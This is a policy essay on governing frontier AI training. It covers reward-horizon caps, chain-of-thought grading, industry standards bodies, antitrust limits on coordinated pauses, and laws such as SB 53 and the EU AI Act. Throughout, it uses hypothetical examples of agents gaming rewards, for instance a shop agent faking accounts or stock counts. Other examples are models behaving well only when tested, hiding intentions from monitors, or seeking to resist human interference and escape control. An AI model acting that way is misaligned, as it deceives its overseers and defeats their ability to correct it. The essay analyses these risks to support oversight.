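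Most of the guidelines concern evaluators and monitoring. Under them, The Indian Express reports, developers should avoid rewarding hacks, have both AI agents and people check the training data, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor training live with a system that can alert staff and pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

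OpenAI went further in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access, and describes how the company has cut off its research clusters. Like the chain-of-thought norm, this training restriction is clear about what to avoid, and it benefits the developer, whose agents are less likely to attack somebody else's computers. Developers probably give up more by following it, since some useful tasks involve real websites.

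The internet rule would limit some outcome-based training as a side effect. An agent in a sealed environment cannot run a real online shop and earn reward from its sales. But it could still run a simulated shop for a year and earn reward from the simulated profit, so the rule doesn't limit the time horizon of training tasks.

A safety-case rule could address long horizons without a numerical cap. A developer that wanted to reward a shop agent for a whole year's profit would have to explain, with evidence, why the agent would not learn to falsify the accounts. A one-day horizon would need less explanation. How well the rule worked would depend on who judged the explanations.

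For now, OpenAI judges its own safety cases. It requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage, and its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, under oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. People who want a model to advance may still be too easily persuaded that it is safe, especially if a rival has just released a better one. Outside assessors could reduce this problem by publishing their own opinion of each safety case, but they could not remove it unless the company agreed to wait for their approval.

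### A standards authority on the model of FINRA

A shared body could apply one standard to several companies. Hassabis proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body led by the United States that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

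On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information later reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

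Without federal backing, the planned authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. US law requires brokers to accept this kind of oversight, so a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules can't leave and keep trading with the public. No law yet binds AI developers to the planned authority, so a developer could refuse to join, or leave when a rule became expensive, and keep training models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that any such regulator's effectiveness would depend on choices its designers were then making. In the reported plan, the companies have not set out the authority's enforcement powers, which are among the most important of those choices.

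Its reported tasks would be to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. They do not include limiting how companies train. Tests before release could catch a shop agent that falsified its accounts clumsily, but they would be less useful against one that had learned, over many long training episodes, to falsify them only when nobody was testing it.

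Certification could still help a training restriction indirectly, by letting customers reward restraint they can't see. If a trusted auditor certified that a developer kept to a particular method, a bank or a government department could require the certificate before buying. This would work only if enough customers cared, and many might prefer the more capable product.

Companies outside the founding group may also see the authority as a threat. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies setting them. His complaint has some force for a training restriction, because a leader that had already trained its models over long horizons could support a cap that stopped smaller rivals from catching up. The founders could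 partly answer this objection by giving outsiders a vote on the standards, but competitors that write rules together may also face antitrust claims.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

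Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, paying particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. It must also make sure that its models don't break into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, checks whether these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

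A company could comply with all of this while training on tasks of any length and with any reward. It would have to monitor what the model was learning, but would not have to change its method unless it found a problem. The accord therefore encourages hardening evaluators much more than restricting training.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of these commitments. CNA reported that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce the internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for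 auditing their controls.

On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Auditors at different companies could then start with different ideas of what is adequate. If a company misses a date, the other companies and the White House can complain publicly, but the accord doesn't let anyone impose a fine or stop a training run.

The minimum standards due in January are an early opportunity to add a training rule. The chain-of-thought norm would be the easiest to include, because OpenAI has already written a version of it and an auditor could check what each grader receives. A ban on live internet access during training might be next, if other companies could afford it. A cap on horizon would need a definition that covered the hard cases and an auditor with access to the reward code. Companies would also have to accept a limit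 on long-task training just as it was becoming more valuable to them.

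## Agreements between competitors and antitrust law

If the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to cap their training horizons, their customers could sue them. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to offer less, and it has no clear exception for safety. This could stop even developers that trusted each other completely and could read each other's reward code from making such an agreement.

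### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would cover a huge number of ordinary business contracts.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal **per se**, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the court doesn't consider their reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the **rule of reason**, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm, and the companies must then show a benefit. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less restriction.

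Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, though only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a cap on horizon made the service worth 5% less for a year. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the developers would owe them $360 million.

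The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which suggests that a court applying the rule of reason could not weigh lives saved against slower progress. A professional association had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so judges could consider only how the ban affected competition, not whether competition was bad for engineering.

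Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the difference is mostly scale. A better distinction may be that the engineers banned price competition rather than simply agreeing to avoid a dangerous way of building.

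### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a detailed scheme for restraint by several developers:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
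4. The first developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the problem and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar" models, but they mention design, size, training data and computing power. Developers could also define similarity by training method. Under that definition, if one company's shop agent learned to falsify its accounts during year-long episodes, the other companies would pause training on episodes that long, which would be a temporary training restriction.

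The scheme has four versions, and Felstead's two papers assess the legal risk of each.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, using contractual penalties | The developers together | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
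| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | None for pauses that the law requires |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to introduce, but they like it least because nobody enforces it and a single developer that carries on might cause severe harm. Under a pausing agreement, developers would sign a contract that penalizes any developer that breaks it, but a developer might still decide to pay the penalty and continue.

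Alaga and Schuett favour the mutual auditor, which seems to them close to the best compromise between what would help society and what developers would accept. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any participant's model fails. Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but stressed that they were not antitrust experts.

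Felstead is less confident, because under these contracts one developer's failed test stops another developer's work, much as if the two had agreed directly. Courts have also found conspiracies among competitors that dealt with each other only through a go-between. With an independent auditor and objective tests, developers could at least argue for the rule of reason.

### Why an effective agreement is easy to prove

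In his 2026 article, Felstead points out that whatever makes a pause effective also helps to prove that an agreement exists. For a pause to work, developers need a firm commitment, a duty to notify each other, a way to verify compliance and a penalty for cheating, all of which a plaintiff's lawyer could use as evidence.

Developers that wanted to cap their training horizons would have to define a step, record changes to the reward code and let outside assessors read it, because a vague promise would not reassure their rivals. They therefore could not keep their agreement vague or secret, as companies that fix prices can try to do. If the developers inspected each other's code directly, they would also be exchanging trade secrets, which is a separate antitrust concern. Assessors could avoid this by reporting only whether each company had complied, but that would leave just as much evidence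 of the agreement.

Developers could instead act separately, with one announcing a cap on horizon and others following if they thought it wise. Courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy, even when companies watch each other closely. But in an assurance game, a developer wants to restrain itself only if its rivals will too, so it would naturally say "we will if you will". If the rivals publicly accept, the exchange starts to look like a contract.

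The threat of damages can also turn the assurance game described earlier into a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, mutual restraint is worth 4 to a developer, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 3. If mutual restraint also brought expected damages of 1.5, it would be worth only 2.5, and a developer would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would not. This assumes that developers pay damages mainly for agreements they keep, which is plausible because customers lose little from an agreement that everyone ignores.

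### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The subscribers want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

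According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive posts the same day as acceptance. They also cite a July letter in which senior staff at several companies asked governments to support a global slowdown. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported that they do not object to one company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

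The public evidence of an agreement seems weak. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside assessors access, but he did not name a speed, a date or a limit on training. Musk said only "Dario is right". Google went on to release several new models that autumn. But if the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages, which could show either that the four companies had an agreement or that each made its own decisions.

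The court has not yet decided whether the companies broke the law. In the latest reported ruling, it rejected SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling is procedural and gives little indication of who will win.

The four defendants, or their parent companies, also signed the White House accord. Legal 500 points out that the accord gives them no immunity, even though the government brought them together to regulate themselves. Their work on common standards could therefore become evidence in this or another lawsuit.

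### Requests for a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem in his essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

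An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects the responses of four current and former officials. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use it to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

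Kanter's answer is reassuring for companies that want to test models together, but he also said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. A company that believes a cap on horizon is commercially viable only if its rivals adopt one too would disagree. Ferguson's suspicion also has some basis, as did Aidan Gomez's complaint that the leading developers were forming a "cartel".

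The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September. It can also review a company's plan in advance and say whether it intends to object. A favourable letter about a training rule would reduce the risk of a federal lawsuit and might influence a judge, but it would not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead therefore thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, but considers such a law unlikely soon.

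### The argument that preventing catastrophe is lawful

A more ambitious defence is that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful **ancillary restraints**, which are limits on competition that serve a larger, legitimate collaboration and are reasonably necessary to it. Courts judge such restraints under the rule of reason.

In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers planned to share a building and promised not to sell each other's main products there. Without the promise, either might have refused to build next to a rival. Felstead quotes the judge as saying that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". The Supreme Court has made a similar allowance for sports leagues, because teams can't offer a match without agreeing on its rules.

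Applied to AI, the argument is that developers are working together to make advanced AI safe enough to sell, and that a pause or a cap on horizon is part of that work. Without it, a catastrophe could destroy the market. But developers can do joint safety research without restricting how each of them trains its models, so a court may conclude that the restraint was the main purpose of the agreement. The developers would also have to prove that the danger was real, although their own experts disagree about it. If their defence amounts to saying that competition in AI is too dangerous, it is the same as the engineers' argument.

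The doctrine fits some narrow training restrictions much better. If several developers build a shared set of tests for reward hacking and promise not to train their models on it, the promise is necessary to the project because training on the tests would ruin them. A promise not to grade the chain of thought might also qualify if the developers were building a shared monitor that had to read it. It is harder to think of a joint project that would need a cap on horizon.

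### A training rule as a safety standard

The law firm Holland & Knight lists three things developers might agree to limit under Amodei's plan: computing power, the "nature and structure of training runs", and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on horizon falls in the second category. It is less obviously a limit on output than a pause would be, because each developer could still train as many models as it liked, release them when ready and set its own prices.

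Developers could therefore present the cap as a safety standard. The Supreme Court considered such standards in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), where makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The Court said that agreeing on a standard implicitly means agreeing not to make or buy some products, but that standards can benefit competition if the process for setting them prevents commercial interests from biasing the result. A cap written by the few companies that already lead the industry would have trouble meeting that condition.

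Felstead notes that a federal law applies the rule of reason to standards bodies. The law does not extend that treatment to participating companies, so a standards authority for AI might be safer from a lawsuit than the developers that follow its rules.

A court would also ask what customers lose. Antitrust law protects quality and innovation as well as low prices, and a cap on horizon could make agents worse at long tasks. Developers need an agreement on horizons because a capped model may be less useful than a rival's, but customers would claim that same loss of usefulness as harm. Developers give up little at present by following the chain-of-thought norm, so customers have little to complain about and developers have less need for an agreement.

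Even under the rule of reason, a plaintiff could argue that developers could use better evaluators instead, which would make the models just as safe without limiting how anyone trained them. To rebut this, developers would need evidence that shorter horizons prevent a deception that hardened evaluators miss. MONA's experiments offer initial evidence, but they consist of two-step exercises and a game on a grid, which may not convince a judge.

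Developers could lower the antitrust risk by having an open standards body define a voluntary cap on horizon and certify the companies that met it. A plaintiff would then find it harder to show that competitors had promised each other anything. But a developer would have no assurance that its rivals would adopt the cap unless enough customers insisted on the certificate.

### Sharing evaluators

The closest American precedent for sharing evaluator techniques is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2014. According to Mondaq, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could exchange signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The statement did not cover sensitive commercial information such as prices, output, costs and strategic plans.

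Much of the work on evaluators fits this description. A trick that lets a program pass a test without doing the task is like a sign of an attack, and the repaired test is like a defence. If a developer's shop-running agent learns to pass stock counts by moving stock between warehouses just before each one, the developer can warn its rivals and send them a better test. It should not tell them that its next agent will train on five-year simulations and go on sale in March. Even the warning might reveal what the developer is training its models to do, so the developer could remove those details or send the warning through an intermediary.

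In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, according to Felstead. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing and sharing information about threats lawful, but thinks the rule of reason would be a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation.

A European case shows where technical cooperation becomes illegal. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler had revealed the cartel and paid no fine. The cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank allowed more thorough cleaning between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel before a refill, and so avoided competing to clean better than the law required. It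 was the first time the Commission had treated limits on technical development alone as a cartel, without any price fixing or division of customers.

The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation: a standard shape for the opening of the AdBlue tank, discussions of the liquid's quality, and joint development of software to control the dose. This cooperation helped the companies make the technology work without limiting how well any of them could clean the exhaust.

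Developers that shared better tests would be in a similar position, provided that each remained free to go further. If they agreed that nobody would test a model for longer than two weeks, or use a stricter evaluator than the shared one, they would repeat the carmakers' offence. A cap on horizon has a different purpose, because the developers would be trying to improve public safety, whereas the carmakers agreed to do less for public health. But the carmakers' case undermines the defence that a training rule is harmless to competition because it leaves prices alone.

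## National law

Unlike a private agreement, a law that capped training horizons would bind every developer in the country, and customers couldn't sue developers for conspiring when they had only obeyed it. Even a single American state could in principle pass such a law without breaking federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell. The growers could not lawfully have agreed this limit among themselves, but the Sherman Act did not stop the state from imposing it.

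The European, Californian and New York laws on advanced AI contain no such cap, and neither do the plans for a federal law that Anthropic and OpenAI published in November 2026. The closest proposal is an older one from academics.

### Banning capable long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, argued that governments should prohibit developers from building some agents. They define a **long-term planning agent** as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition covers agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons and systems that imitate such agents, but not systems that only imitate people.

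The definition covers some hard cases for rules on rewards, such as a developer copying the decisions of an agent that someone else trained on yearly profit, or having a program pick the most profitable of a thousand year-long business plans. But it probably doesn't cover an agent trained to maximise one day's profit at a time, even if the developer then leaves that agent in charge of a shop for a year.

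Cohen and colleagues base their case for a ban on the agent's incentives. An agent that maximises reward over a long period has a reason to stop people from interfering if they may withhold that reward. A weak agent can do little about this, but a very capable one might succeed. Testing whether an agent would try is dangerous if the test gives it a real chance to escape control. If the chance is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well, so a good result proves little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't rely on safety tests to decide which of these agents to allow.

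This challenges the view that effort should go to evaluators, because it implies that evaluators will fail for the systems that matter most. Shah, who distinguishes wanting a high score from wanting to seize power, might disagree. Cohen and colleagues think that wanting a high score would give a sufficiently capable system a reason to seize power. The disagreement is partly about how capable the system is, and nobody knows at what level of capability tests would stop being informative.

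Regulators couldn't use tests to identify the forbidden agents, so Cohen and colleagues want them to list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources needed to build a long-term planner with those capabilities. Regulators would then treat any planner built with that many resources as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues compare the approach to nuclear regulation, which controls uranium as well as bombs. The equivalent of uranium would include large pre-trained models that a developer could turn into a dangerous planner at modest extra cost. Developers would have to tell the regulator about these resources, how they made them, and what code they run on them. Production controls would restrict the transfer of these resources and forbid their use to build a dangerous planner.

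The proposal would disrupt companies more now than in 2024. OpenAI now trains models for tasks that can take days or weeks, so a cautious regulator might have to ban products that companies already plan to sell. The uranium comparison is also weaker for models whose weights are public, because copying a file is much easier than enriching uranium. A ban based on resources would ignore differences in training that affect how dangerous a model is. Two shop agents might start from the same large model, one trained with credit from a whole year and the other with MONA's one-step horizon. The definition arguably covers only the first, but the regulator would need to read the reward code to tell them apart.

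### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Takayuki Osogami shares the concern about agents that plan far ahead but would regulate them by how far they operate autonomously. He objects to rules based on training compute because an agent can gain much of its ability from computation while it runs. He would instead look at the sequences of actions an agent carries out, which a regulator can observe more easily than their effects on the world.

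The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible sequences over five steps and 10²⁰ over twenty. A person who approves the shop agent's plans every five steps therefore has far fewer possibilities to consider each time than one who checks after twenty.

Such a rule would not restrict training. A developer could train its agent on a year's profit and then stop it every afternoon for approval. If long-horizon training had taught the agent to deceive its reviewers, it could do so at each daily approval. But the rule would restrict the agent that was trained on single days and runs the shop for a year, which the ban on long-term planners probably misses. A government could use both rules, since each covers cases the other misses.

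Counting actions has the same weakness as counting steps for a cap on horizon. A single action might send one email or run a program that sends a million. A longer sequence is not always more dangerous either, since an agent might spend a thousand steps sorting receipts and only two stealing a password. A regulator would have to weigh actions by what they could do, which requires some of the judgement that Osogami's measure was meant to avoid. Reviewers who had to approve thousands of harmless steps might also stop reading them.

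### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

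| Law | Disclosure | Risk management | Outside audit | Limit on training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents for regulators, and a public summary of training data | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Not required by the Act itself, though its code of practice generally expects outside evaluation | None |
| SB 53 | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Not required, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | None |
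| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much like SB 53 | Much like SB 53, with 72 hours to report incidents | Not required | None |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose rewards. It requires technical documents that describe the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that trained a shop agent on yearly profit should therefore have to record this for regulators, who could use it to decide whether a cap on horizon was needed. Under the voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, they are also expected to report how they trained a model. The code lists ways of making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent among emerging safety measures, but does not forbid graders from reading the reasoning.

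Regulators with serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk can require a developer to reduce it, and can restrict or withdraw the model. They might use these powers against a training method, though demanding better safeguards for the finished model would be simpler.

SB 53 could indirectly make a training restriction binding, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. If a developer wrote a one-day cap on horizon into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce it. But the developer could later change the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore protects much better against secret breaches of a promise than against a developer openly withdrawing one, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

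Fines for broken promises also encourage developers to promise less. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that developers will file one document for the law and keep another "for real". A developer unsure whether it can keep to a cap on horizon has good reason to leave the cap out of the legal document.

The incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which is close to the danger at issue here. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. A shop agent that faked its stock counts would probably not qualify, although a developer could learn a great deal about long-horizon training from many small cases like this. The law also protects certain employees who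 report catastrophic dangers. An engineer who saw a rise in training horizons would have no breach to report, but could still be protected if there were good reason to think the change created such a danger.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over certain harms. A certifying body could have made a training restriction a condition of its certificate. But certification would have been voluntary, and a body that earned fees from developers might have hesitated to set a condition they disliked.

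### Amodei's outline for Congress

Amodei had been asking for a federal law for months. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow compared with AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would have let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the danger also had to be imminent, and that critics accused the company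 of dictating acceptable body counts. An imminence requirement would be a particular problem for a rule on training, because a developer chooses an agent's rewards long before anyone knows what the agent will do.

Amodei's outline, published on 30 November, goes further. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside assessors, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on capability that depend on safety. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process". Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because nobody can measure the risks well.

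The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a developer finished such a model on 1 January, a 90-day wait would keep the model from writing training code for the next one until April. Older models could still help, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

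Lifland's group estimates that such a wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. The model gives a delay of only two or three days for Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

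A delay required by law disadvantages a developer much less than a voluntary one because its domestic rivals must wait too. With Gan's values for a race among three developers, one developer would accept a two-month delay alone only if the delay lowered cumulative hazard by about 0.165. Under a rule that bound all three, a reduction of 0.005 would be enough. This comparison holds only if the law covers every serious rival, which a national law can't ensure.

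The 90-day wait restricts which models may help with training, but not how developers reward models. A developer could spend the wait preparing to train the successor on year-long tasks. The wait would still be useful if outside assessors spent it looking for deception, though the extra time would not make them better at detecting it.

Amodei's fifth principle could go further. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that summarises the plan, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting them, even if there were no imminent danger. In principle, the agency could require developers to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, or to justify any reward that depended on results more than a week away. Congress would then not have to define a time horizon in a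 statute, and the agency could change the definition when developers found a way around it.

Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power. Lifland instead favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would not require officials to judge whether each model was safe. Zvi supports mandatory reports and tests but asks what would make them effective, since a company that doesn't care about their purpose could satisfy many reporting rules with a well-written document. Both objections are reasons to prefer a specific training rule to a general duty to be safe, as long as the rule forbids something dangerous. An official can more easily establish that a grader read the chain of thought than that a model presents an unacceptable risk.

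### OpenAI's memo of the same day

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also published a memo on 30 November. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argued for shared standards that would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. The main reason to mandate such standards is that they would keep a careful developer from losing ground to a careless one.

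Amodei worries mainly about AI that people build or use badly, and believes developers can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On their view, a limit on capability would be necessary even if a training rule removed every incentive to deceive.

They favour Pachocki's perplexity measure for setting the thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity does not capture post-training, but their suggested test for passing the first threshold does, because it concerns whether people can still monitor the models. A developer that penalised suspicious thoughts, and so taught its model to hide its intentions, could fail the test if the assessors noticed. The test would discourage this method without banning it. But a model that hides its intentions well looks very much like one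 with nothing to hide, so a direct rule about what graders may see would be safer than relying on the test result.

The memo is less specific than Amodei's essay about who should enforce the standards. Amodei wants Congress to make them binding on every developer. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Altman and Brockman ask every frontier developer to share OpenAI's commitment never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. A developer could sincerely make that commitment and still believe its own year-long training was safe.

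### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading companies shape rules to suit themselves. Since at least October 2025, Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. In August 2026, he called the idea of a FINRA for AI a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China won. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him as writing, after Amodei's November essay, that the capture "could not be more obvious".

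Sacks's argument rests on fixed costs. If tests, audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and half for a start-up with $20 million. He thinks such rules are particularly unsuitable for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

David Sacks's best evidence is a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what leading models now use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection to it. Hot Air attributes the figure to sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and contrasts it with Amodei's claim that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. If the figure is right, a law aimed at the frontier could cover companies well behind it.

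A threshold below the frontier is not always evidence of capture, though. Patel and Han estimate that training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or roughly 6.6 times every three years. At that rate, a developer using 10²⁵ operations in 2026 could match a model that took 6.6 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Their estimate comes from small models and may not hold at this scale, but a lawmaker who thought the best models of 2023 worth regulating would have some reason to choose 10²⁵.

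Anthropic responds to the charge by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported. A revenue test like SB 53's helps a start-up more than a higher compute threshold, since a small company may rent a lot of computing power before it earns anything. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden. Ya Libnan reports that safety advocates have the opposite worry, because people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

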